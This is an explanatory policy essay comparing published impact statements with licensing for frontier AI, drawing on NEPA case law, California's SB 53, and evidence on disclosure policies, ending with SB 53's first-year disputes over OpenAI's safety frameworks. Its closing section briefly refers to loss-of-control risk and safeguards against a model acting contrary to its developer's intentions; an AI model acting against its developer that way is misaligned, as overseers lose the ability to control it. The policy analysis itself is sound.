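# Published impact statements or permission before release: two ways to regulate frontier AI

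## Publishing effects and asking permission: the basic distinction

Frontier AI regulation is law and policy on the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments have two main ways to act before such a model comes into use. They can require the developer (the company or other body that trains the model) to study the model's likely effects and publish the results, or they can forbid the developer to train or release the model until a public authority agrees.

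The usual precedent for a duty to publish is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US statute. According to *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), federal agencies must release a detailed statement on the environmental effects of their major actions, but the Supreme Court has held that NEPA does not require them to favor the environment in their decisions. The usual precedent for requiring permission is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it.

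An impact statement is a published study of an action's likely effects and alternatives, made before the action is taken. A disclosure-only duty is a legal duty to carry out and publish such a study, but it gives no official the power to refuse the action. Under an approval gate, or licence, the action is unlawful until an authority permits it.

### What a frontier model is

Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, uses "frontier AI models" to mean the most advanced models of a given time, so the list changes whenever a developer trains a better one. In May 2026 Sexton listed seven, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Statutes need a more precise definition, and most legislators have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The laws of California and New York set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed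 by 26 zeros. The European Union's AI Act sets it at a tenth of that and also lets officials designate models below the threshold based on their capabilities.

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's online archive of AI legislation reproduces as *California SB 53* (2025). It covers only foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and it counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited the duty to publish a safety framework to these companies and required a less stringent report from smaller developers.

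Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for the compute thresholds. When the Biden administration first set a threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023, no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass it in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Developers can also reach high capability with little training compute, for instance through distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Newer reasoning models spend much of their computation answering questions rather than in training. Two equally capable models can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Such errors burden developers more under an approval gate, because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to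 wait for permission, whereas under a disclosure-only duty it has to write a report.

### Training, internal use and release

During training, the developer's computers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that help determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer can then use the model for its own purposes, such as writing code or doing research (internal use). It can also give access to a few chosen customers or partners (limited release), or to anyone who signs up (general release). Sexton notes that in the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted their latest models to selected organizations because the models were so good at cyberattack and defense that the companies wanted security holes patched quickly.

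A law has to specify which of these stages it covers. SB 53 requires a public report when a developer "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Lending the model to an outside tester does not count. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, so a limited release can also trigger the report. A separate duty covers internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so officials may learn of a risk well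 before the public does.

Regulators must also choose the stage at which to require a licence. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues report in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that most proposals for AI licences would apply at deployment. Some advocates want a licence for development as well, because a thief could steal a dangerous model before release, or the developer might never intend to release it widely and so never need a deployment licence.

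How a developer releases a model also determines whether anyone can take it back. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can monitor use, add safeguards or switch the model off. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download (open weights), it gives up that control. People with enough computing power can run their own copies, retrain them to remove the safeguards and pass them on. Deleting the original download or ordering the model's withdrawal doesn't remove the copies people already have. Any check meant to keep an open-weight model out of circulation therefore has to come before release. Even then it can miss something. Guha and colleagues point out that fine-tuning, better prompting and added software tools can raise a model's capabilities after a regulator has judged it to be below a threshold.

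### One finished model under two rules

Suppose a fictional company, Larch, finishes training a model in March and wants to sell access to it in April. Larch's own tests show that the model is very good at finding security holes in software.

Under a disclosure-only duty, Larch writes a report on what it tested and found, which uses it intends and which safeguards it has added. A full impact statement on the NEPA pattern would also discuss alternatives, such as giving security firms access first. Larch then publishes the report and can open access the same day. SB 53 works roughly this way, since it requires the developer to publish a report before or at release but doesn't require any official to approve it. Larch may redact passages to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. It would break the law if it published nothing, made a materially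 false statement about catastrophic risk or, if it is a large developer, departed from its own published safety framework. Releasing a model that Larch described as dangerous in its own report would not in itself be a violation, as long as its framework allowed the release.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain the reasoning behind this design in *Trust but Verify* (2026). AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but delay may leave the public exposed. They present SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies get some means of checking their claims. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency,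 safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds signs of a wider consensus on published safety frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

Under an approval gate, Larch submits its evidence to an agency and cannot lawfully sell access in April unless the agency has approved by then. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's version "approval regulation", in which the state requires a minimum of experiments and bases the licence at least partly on their results. The agency may ask Larch for more tests, attach conditions or refuse. A backlog, such as forty applications for six reviewers, would also delay Larch's approval, even if its evidence were good.

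Larch may also have to apply again after it updates its model. Developers update their models often, sometimes to repair faults, and Guha and colleagues note that a licensing authority must define how substantial an update has to be to require a new application. SB 53 raises the same difficulty, since a "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but under that law large developers describe in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial enough.

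### Three questions that separate the instruments

What happens if the state does nothing? Who has to prove what? And may an official say no because the model is too dangerous, or only because the paperwork is incomplete?

If no official ever opens Larch's file, the company may still release its model under a disclosure-only duty, but not under an approval requirement. Guha and colleagues likewise define licensing as authorization to do something "otherwise legally prohibited." A waiting period is an intermediate arrangement in which the developer gives notice and may go ahead after a fixed time unless the authority objects. An understaffed agency would delay releases if its approval were required, but would let them proceed under a waiting period.

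The burden of proof also differs. With a disclosure-only duty, Larch has to show that it carried out the study and reported it honestly. Anyone who wants to keep the model off the market must find another legal ground and prove their case. With an approval gate, Larch has to show that the model meets the agency's standard, and the agency can reject the application if doubts remain.

An agency that decides whether to permit a release needs a standard to apply. Guha and colleagues compare setting one with designing crash tests, which engineers can base on common road accidents because they know how people use cars. A general-purpose model has no single task, and its developer may not know the full range of uses when training ends. Carpenter and Ezell argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the regulated product is hard to define and the harms are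 deeply uncertain. The lack of a clear standard is less of a problem for disclosure, since a developer can publish its uncertainty, but an agency that must answer yes or no has to settle on some threshold.

NEPA never obliges an agency to drop a project because it is harmful, although courts can halt a project until the agency has completed the procedure. SB 53 also contains no power to refuse a release. A Senate draft would create one. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block models it considers unsafe. Such a power would be a stop order rather than a licence if developers could release without asking and officials intervened only against particular models. For open weights, a stop order may come too late.

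A formally voluntary review is also a de facto licence if developers cannot in practice refuse or ignore it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, works with some developers on a voluntary basis, according to Sexton. The White House reviews of 2026 have made de facto licensing a current issue.

### Registration, auditing, certification and liability

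Guha and colleagues at Stanford University use three features to compare four common proposals for regulating AI. They describe the classification as approximate.

| Instrument | Information goes to the public | Government reviews or approves | Applies before the model reaches the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | No | Limited | Yes |
| Licensing | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
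| Auditing | No | Yes | No |

An impact statement only partly fits the table's disclosure row. NEPA requires the statement before the agency acts, and SB 53 requires the report no later than the model's release. Both laws make information public without requiring approval, as disclosure does, but they set the kind of deadline that the table associates with registration and licensing.

The remaining instruments differ on the three questions. Registration requires a developer to file information with the government, usually before it acts. Once the filing is complete, the developer can release the model without waiting for a reply, and normally nobody rules on whether the model is safe. In an audit, an assessor checks the system against a standard, and a bad result prevents release only if another rule requires a pass. Certification attests that a person or product has reached a stated level,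 and it is mandatory only where the law forbids going ahead without it. Liability leaves the developer free to release the model but makes the developer pay afterwards if the injured party can prove a case in court.

Legislators and agencies do not use these labels consistently. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but it first analyzes the costs and benefits of each one in detail, and Guha and colleagues count this among the registration schemes that function as licensing. They argue that a duty to publish can also function as licensing, or even as a ban, if the required study costs so much that few developers can afford it.

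### Criteria for comparison

A regulator can make two opposite mistakes with a model like Larch's. Letting a dangerous model through is a false approval, and blocking or delaying a safe one is a false refusal. Two criteria for judging a regulatory instrument are therefore how many dangerous models it stops and how many safe ones it delays. Three others are how prone it is to capture, in which a regulator is steered toward the interests of the companies it regulates; how much compliance costs new entrants compared with established firms; and how enforceable it is, including against open weights and developers abroad.

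## How environmental impact statements work, and what an AI version would need

US federal agencies have written environmental impact statements under NEPA since 1970, so there are more than fifty years of evidence on how a duty to study and publish works in practice. The statement is the last stage of a screening procedure, and most federal decisions never reach it.

### From proposal to decision

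*The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), as Congress amended it in 2023, requires environmental review only for a "major Federal action", one that the agency determines is subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. NEPA doesn't apply to a company that builds a solar plant with private money on private land and needs no federal approval. If the plant would stand on land that the Bureau of Land Management runs, the company needs the bureau's permission, and the bureau's decision on that permission is a federal action. The company then has to wait while the bureau carries out the required review.

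The bureau first checks whether a categorical exclusion applies. These exclusions cover types of action that an agency has found normally have no significant effect on the environment. Excluded actions need little paperwork, although officials still look for unusual features such as critical habitat on the site. The Federation of American Scientists estimates in *Building a Comprehensive NEPA Database to Facilitate Innovation* that 94 percent of NEPA analyses are categorical exclusions, 5 percent are environmental assessments and 1 percent are full impact statements.

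An environmental assessment is a short public document used when the agency expects no significant effect or cannot tell. It leads either to a finding of no significant impact, which closes the review, or to a full statement. *Redesigning NEPA Regulation to Unleash American Energy*, from rebuilding.tech, argues for narrower reviews and puts the share of assessments that end in a finding of no significant impact at 95 to 99 percent. That high share doesn't prove that the assessments are a formality, because a company can move or shrink its project until the expected harm drops below the threshold. According to ACUS, the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House office that oversees NEPA, has issued guidance on using mitigation to avoid a finding of significant impact.

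If the bureau can reasonably foresee a significant effect, it must write the full statement. It publishes a notice of intent and asks the public for comments on effects and alternatives. The statement then has to cover:

- the foreseeable environmental effects;
- the harmful effects that nobody could avoid if the project went ahead;
- a reasonable range of alternatives, including taking no action;
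- the relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity;
- any irreversible commitment of federal resources.

The bureau must also consult agencies with relevant expertise and make their comments public. Since 2023, agencies have had to let a project's sponsor draft the statement under supervision, but the agency must evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it. The process ends with a record of decision, in which the bureau states what it chose and why.

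A Congressional Research Service report on H.R. 4776, the SPEED Act, explains that completing a NEPA review neither grants nor denies approval, though an agency may need the completed review before it can authorize a project. Other statutes generally govern the authorization itself, so NEPA imposes a disclosure duty that usually accompanies a separate approval requirement.

### Why courts call NEPA procedural

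Early NEPA reviews typically ran to fewer than ten pages. The statute has no clause letting citizens sue to enforce it, as Dobkin (2025) points out in *NEPA Narrowed*. Most opponents who sue over a project instead use the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute for challenging final decisions of federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*.

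In 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. made the duty enforceable in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The commission licensed nuclear power plants, including one at Calvert Cliffs on Chesapeake Bay. Its rules required an environmental report in each application file, but its hearing boards didn't have to consider the report unless someone raised an environmental objection. The court rejected this arrangement and held that officials had to weigh the environmental evidence themselves at each important stage. Judges could reverse a decision if officials hadn't done so, but would rarely overturn one if officials had weighed the evidence in good faith.

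The Supreme Court later limited judges to checking that agencies had followed the procedure. In *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen* (1980), the housing department had approved a site for low-income housing in Manhattan, partly because moving the project would delay it by two years. An appeals court thought the department had given the delay too much weight and the environment too little. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that once officials have considered the environmental consequences, judges may not tell them how much weight to give those consequences.

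*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. The appeals court had demanded a complete plan for offsetting the damage and a worst-case analysis, but the Supreme Court required neither. It wrote that NEPA prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." The Forest Service had to discuss ways to reduce the harm, but it could have approved the resort even if it expected the area's entire mule deer herd to disappear.

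In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how closely judges may review an impact statement. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after preparing a statement of some 3,600 pages. The appeals court found the statement defective because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's summary, it held that the appeals court had failed to defer to the Board and had wrongly required it to study projects separate from the railway in time or place. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion summed up the principle of review in one word, "Deference", and ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, counted eleven uses of it. The law firm Perkins Coie adds in *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting"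 NEPA Decision* that even when a statement is defective, a court need not always strike down the approval based on it.

The Supreme Court has never ruled in favor of a NEPA challenge, according to a Cato Institute article on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The article blames lower courts for turning a procedural statute into one that often stopped federal projects. Critics and defenders of NEPA can probably agree that lower-court judges made a statute with no enforcement clause hard for agencies to ignore by reading the studies closely.

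### Page limits, deadlines and the loss of common rules

In 2023 the U.S. Congress limited impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for a project of extraordinary complexity, and assessments to 75. But citations and appendices don't count toward these limits, so an agency can move its detailed analysis into appendices. Congress also gave agencies two years to finish a statement and one year for an assessment. An agency that cannot meet a deadline may extend it in consultation with the applicant, and must report missed deadlines to Congress each year. If an agency misses a deadline, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new schedule, normally of no more than 90 days.

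Federal agencies no longer have a common set of NEPA regulations. CEQ issued only guidelines until 1977, when President Carter ordered it to write regulations and told other agencies to comply. The regulations followed in 1978 and supplied much of the procedure people associate with NEPA, such as publishing a draft statement before the final one. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. CEQ then concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies and removed the regulations. Its final rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), took effect on January 8, 2026. CEQ had received about 108,000 submissions, most of them form letters, and made no changes in response.

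According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency now works mainly from its own procedures. The statute still applies, but the Bureau of Land Management and the Department of Energy may run their reviews differently. Farber (2026) concluded in October, in *What's Left of NEPA?*, that the statute had been dramatically weakened over the previous three years, and Congress weakened it again five weeks later.

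### How long reviews take and who wins in court

Officials know little about the typical NEPA review. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Congress's auditors could not establish in 2014 how many reviews agencies carried out each year. The available figures mostly cover full impact statements, which are the most complex 1 percent of reviews.

In 2020, CEQ published a study of 1,276 statements that agencies had completed between 2010 and 2018. The time from the notice of intent to the record of decision averaged 4.5 years. The median was 3.5 years, as a few very slow reviews raised the average. A companion study found that final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, more than four times the ordinary limit Congress later set, although the count and the limit treat appendices differently. The White House now gives 4.5 years as the average length of a permitting review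 for an energy project, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

Lawsuits can add further delay. Joule Post cites a July 2025 study by the research institute Resources for the Future, which covered solar and wind projects that completed full impact statements. Opponents challenged nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects in court. The challenged projects took 53 months to reach operation, compared with 38 months for the others. Litigation probably doesn't account for the whole 15-month gap, because opponents are more likely to sue over large or badly sited projects, which might have been slow anyway.

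The Breakthrough Institute, which favors faster permitting, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Nongovernmental organizations brought 72 percent of them, and ten organizations accounted for about a third of those suits. Agencies won about 80 percent of all the cases and 71 percent of those about energy projects, but the institute estimated that the energy cases still caused an average delay of 3.9 years. That figure may overstate the delay, because the study measured the time from the publication of a review to the end of the appeal, and some projects moved forward during that period.

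If agencies win four cases in five, most suits impose delay without exposing a legal fault. But the threat of litigation may be why agencies win, because an agency that expects a lawsuit writes a more careful study. The appeals record alone cannot separate these effects, and it omits disputes that ended in a trial court or a settlement.

### When a duty to publish delays like a gate

Until December 2026, a judge who found a serious flaw in a statement could cancel the project's approval or halt construction until the agency fixed the statement. "Disclosure-only" was a poor label for this version of NEPA. A missing chapter could stop the solar plant for years, even though NEPA did not require the bureau to refuse the plant, however much harm the statement described.

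The possibility of a lawsuit also slowed projects that nobody challenged. In *Seven County*, the Supreme Court complained that "litigation-averse agencies" were spending more and more time on longer and longer statements. Bloomberg Law quotes Kavanaugh as writing that opponents used NEPA as a "blunt and haphazard tool" to stop or slow construction.

Even so, a NEPA injunction differed from a licence, which a project needs whether or not it has opponents. An injunction required someone to sue and persuade a judge, and once the agency had corrected the study, it could approve the same project. Private litigants therefore had the power to delay, and they tended to use it against projects with organized opponents, which were not necessarily the most harmful projects.

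Congress has now removed most of that power. President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on December 3, 2026, as the White House announced in a fact sheet. Joule Post sets out the main changes:

| | Before the act | Under the act |
|---|---|---|
| Time to sue over a review | Up to six years | 150 days |
| Who may sue | Anyone claiming injury from the decision | Only those who raised the issue in the public comment period and allege direct harm |
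| If the court finds a flaw | It could cancel the approval or halt construction | It sends the review back, and the project may proceed meanwhile |

Judges also can no longer grant a preliminary injunction based only on a potential NEPA violation. The rules on remedies took effect immediately. The requirement to have commented applies only to projects whose comment period falls after the signing, and agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures.

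As a result, NEPA is much closer to a disclosure-only duty, and critics think it has become a weak one. Writing for the environmental law group Earthjustice, Sankar (2026) argued in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that the duty is virtually impossible to enforce without meaningful court remedies, especially against officials acting in bad faith. Seventeen state attorneys general also raised legal concerns about the bill. C2ES Action (2026), a climate advocacy group that supported the bill, conceded in a letter to Congress that the states had raised "hard questions".

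Some delay remains because the bureau still has to complete its statement before it can approve the solar plant, and the statute allows two years for that. The limits that Joule Post describes concern courts, but agencies can also stop projects through their own internal appeals. Law360 reported in *Interior Board Stays BLM Data Center Approval In Nevada* that an Interior Department appeals board stayed the approval of the first data center on federal land because officials had relied on a review written for a solar power facility.

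For an AI law, the choice of remedy matters at least as much as the contents of the statement. If a judge may suspend a model's release until the developer fixes a defective study, opponents can use the requirement to delay releases. If the judge may only order corrections, a developer can publish a poor study, release the model and fix the text later. With open weights, people would already have downloaded the model by then. Fines for late or misleading statements would not let opponents delay a release, but they deter careless work only if they are large compared with the profit from releasing early.

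### What does not carry over to AI

NEPA binds federal agencies. A company that trains a model with its own money and sells access to it generally needs no federal decision, so no NEPA review is triggered. The data center in Nevada needed a review because of the land it would occupy, but that review covered the building's effect on the environment, not the models that would run inside.

Legislators could require AI impact statements for decisions that the government already makes, such as buying a model or funding its development. This would follow NEPA most closely, because an official would have to read the study before deciding. But it would not cover models that the government neither buys nor funds, and a developer could avoid the duty by turning down federal money. Legislators could instead impose a new duty on developers, as California's SB 53 does. This would cover private releases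 but lose several features that make NEPA work.

An AI impact statement would need some independence from the developer. Federal agencies are not always neutral about their own projects, but an AI developer has a direct financial interest in what its study concludes. In one possible compromise, modeled on the 2023 rule on project sponsors, the developer would draft the statement and an agency would supervise the work and take responsibility for the contents. The agency would need staff who could repeat at least some of the tests. It would also gain some control over timing, because the developer could not publish the statement until the agency was satisfied with it.

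An AI version would also need its own route to court. Plaintiffs use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge final agency decisions, but a private company's release of a model isn't an agency decision. An AI statute would have to specify who may challenge an impact statement, the deadline for doing so, and the remedy.

NEPA's rules on evidence would also need rewriting. Agencies may rely on existing data and need not do new research unless it is essential to choosing among alternatives and its cost is reasonable. Little relevant data exists for a new model until someone tests it, so the statute would have to require the tests. The case law is also a poor fit for a study of catastrophic risk. Under *Robertson*, agencies need not analyze the worst case. A 1986 amendment to the CEQ regulations required them to discuss unlikely catastrophes when credible science supported the analysis,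 but it was rescinded with the rest of those regulations. If lawmakers copied the approach of *Seven County*, a developer might also leave out whatever its customers later do with the model, which is a source of much of the danger.

Two years per statement is too slow for a field in which the list of leading models changes within months. Under NEPA, an agency may write one "programmatic" document for a group of related actions and rely on it for five years, unless substantial new circumstances arise. An AI developer could likewise publish one long statement for a family of models and a short supplement for each release. Five years would be far too long for AI, and a large jump in capability would have to trigger a new statement. NEPA's lower levels of review could also be adapted, with an exclusion for routine repairs and a brief assessment for updates whose effects are uncertain.

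### An impact statement for one model

Larch, the fictional developer whose model is very good at finding security holes, could adapt the statutory headings as follows.

| Part of the statement | What Larch would write |
|---|---|
| Purpose and need | Help customers find and repair faults in their software |
| Foreseeable effects | Test results, including how often the model found usable security holes; likely benefits to defenders and harm from attackers; uncertainty in each estimate |
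| Unavoidable harm | Misuse that Larch expects to continue after it adds safeguards, with the evidence for that estimate |
| Alternatives | General access; early access for security firms; access with hacking functions blocked; open weights; do not release |
| Short-term and long-term effects | More attacks in the first months, set against safer software once companies have repaired the faults |
| Irreversible steps | Publication of weights, or disclosure of attack methods that Larch could not withdraw |
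| Comments and decision | Objections from outside experts, Larch's replies, the option it chose and its reasons |

How the purpose is worded largely determines which alternatives the statement must analyze in depth, because NEPA requires only alternatives that meet the proposal's purpose and need. If Larch defined its purpose as "general release in April", the statement could leave out early access for security firms. If Larch defined it as helping customers repair software, several real alternatives would remain.

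The "do not release" option is the counterpart of NEPA's no-action alternative, and it needs its own analysis. Keeping the model private would not eliminate the risk, because Larch might keep using it internally and thieves might steal the weights. Faults that the model could have found would stay open for attackers to discover by other means. NEPA already requires agencies to analyze the environmental harm of not acting.

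Larch could argue that withholding its model would achieve little because a competitor will soon sell something similar. If every competitor made the same argument, each impact statement would report a small effect while the combined effect was large. Environmental lawyers call this the problem of cumulative effects, which the old CEQ regulations required agencies to consider. An AI statute could require two estimates, one of the harm that Larch's release would add to that from models already available and one of the total harm from all comparable models.

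Larch's managers would then sign the record of decision. Under a disclosure-only duty, they could choose general access even if they had favored early access for security firms in their own statement, just as the Forest Service could have approved the ski resort even if that meant losing the deer. The statute would still have to settle whether Larch may open access during the public comment period. Requiring Larch to wait thirty days for comments would add a short waiting period to the duty to publish, but without that requirement outside experts would be commenting on a model already in use.

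## What published assessments have changed in practice

Because a disclosure-only duty cannot itself stop a harmful project or model, it protects people only if somebody acts on the published information. That could happen by four routes:

- The author learns something while writing. Larch's staff might run a test they would otherwise have skipped, find a fault and fix it before release.
- Buyers and investors react. A bank might pick a rival model with better test results, or shareholders might sell.
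- Opponents gain evidence. Campaigners, journalists and plaintiffs can quote the developer's own report in court or before a legislature.
- Regulators learn what is normal. An official who has read fifty reports can tell which developer tests too little.

Each of these routes requires something different from a report. An author can learn from a report that nobody else reads, but only if the results arrive before the decision is made. Buyers need reports they can compare, and opponents need enough detail to prove a claim. Regulators need candid reports, which companies may provide only in confidence.

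### Did impact statements change projects?

Researchers have no clean test of NEPA's effect. The statute applied to all federal agencies from 1970, so there is no comparable group of federal projects without it. Officials also often drop a bad option before publishing a first draft, which makes the effect harder to observe. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and interviews.

Serge Taylor's 1984 book *Making Bureaucracies Think* examined the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, which had both hired environmental specialists to write their impact statements. Taylor found that these specialists gained influence over projects, largely because outside groups could sue if the agency ignored their advice. The Council on Environmental Quality's 1997 review of NEPA's first 25 years credited the statute with making agencies look harder at consequences. It also found that agencies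 often began the study too late to affect the decision, and that some wrote their statements mainly to withstand lawsuits.

The statements' predictions were not especially good. Paul Culhane and colleagues checked 239 forecasts from 29 statements against what later happened, and fewer than a third were clearly accurate. Few were plainly wrong either, because so many were vague. The evidence gives some support to regulating AI through published impact statements, but Taylor's account links the learning to the threat of litigation, most of which Congress removed in December 2026.

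### Toxic emissions, restaurant grades and tap water

The Toxics Release Inventory provides better data. A 1986 law requires US manufacturing plants to report each year how much they release of each of several hundred chemicals, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The law does not limit the releases.

The first figures came out in June 1989. James Hamilton's 1995 article *Pollution as News* compared the reporting companies' share prices that day with the prices predicted from the wider market's movement, and found that the companies had lost an average of $4.1 million in value. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the firms whose shares had fallen most went on to cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industries. This is good evidence that disclosure can change companies' behavior through investors.

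Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, but researchers dispute how much of the decline was real. Plants mostly estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and a plant whose use of a chemical falls just below the reporting threshold can stop reporting it. Lori Bennear calculated that this threshold effect could explain up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the plants' figures with data from the agency's air monitors and found that measured pollution did not always fall when plants reported large drops. The reports on lead and nitric acid looked particularly unreliable. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, so publication does not account for all of the real reductions.

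In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a letter grade for hygiene in the window, and the policy was long the favorite example of disclosure that works. In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed it with better data and found no health effect. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie had earlier found that inspection scores rose, that customers responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent. But the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grades were introduced, so illness would have fallen anyway, and it fell just as much in other counties in the region that had not changed their grading.

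Disclosure has had firmer success with drinking water. US water suppliers must report contaminants and violations to their customers every year, and larger suppliers have to mail the report. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They found that the mailing requirement reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent among the suppliers it covered, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Households can rarely switch water supplier, so pressure from buyers probably doesn't explain the drop. Managers may have wanted to avoid mailing thousands of people a report that admitted a violation.

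*Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, analyzes 18 disclosure policies and argues that disclosure works when readers change what they do because of it, and the disclosing organizations notice and respond as the policy intended. Readers therefore need the information in a usable form when they are making a choice, and they need an alternative to choose. A letter grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions easily, but a technical report on a developer's website meets them only if somebody explains it to readers. For this reason, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends writing AI disclosure rules for journalists, academics and nonprofits instead of ordinary consumers.

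### What developers must publish

Three sets of rules apply, or will soon apply, to frontier developers. The California entries below draw on a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

| | To the public | To officials only | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework (large developers); a report with each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent; summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
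| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| European Union, AI Act | Summary of training data | Technical documentation on request; for the most capable models, risk assessments and serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

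Nearly all the evidence so far comes from California. New York's law has no record yet, and the European Commission has had the power to fine these developers for only four months.

Much of the most useful information goes only to officials. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized totals of incident reports each year starting in 2027, so there is no official public tally for the law's first year. The European rules also rely mainly on disclosure to regulators. The public sees a summary of the training data, while the AI Office in Brussels can see the risk assessment.

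### How much developers disclosed before these laws

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile, scores AI companies on 100 items of information about how they build, test and distribute their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found an average of about 40, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

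Part of the fall occurred because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But scores also fell for most of the companies assessed in both years. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Some companies stopped disclosing information, including AI21 Labs, which had published its training compute and energy use in 2024. Companies commonly published the results of risk tests but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Such overlap can make a model look better than it is.

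Buyers may influence how much companies disclose. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which can ask questions before signing a contract. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. The index can also prompt disclosure. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to submit standardized reports, and the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The 2025 scores date from before SB 53 took effect, so they are a baseline for judging the law.

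### SB 53's first year

SB 53 first led to a set of safety frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of these risks. It then released GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

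OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed both models under an older internal document, its Preparedness Framework, and given Astra the highest rating for cyber risk. But the older framework has no category for loss of control. The dispute shows how the opponents' route works, since the Midas Project could make its charge only because OpenAI had put its promises in writing.

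The watchdog's first charge, in February, led to a dispute over the wording of OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cyber risk, and the Midas Project read the rules as therefore requiring safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and called its own wording "ambiguous". A developer that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from vague wording.

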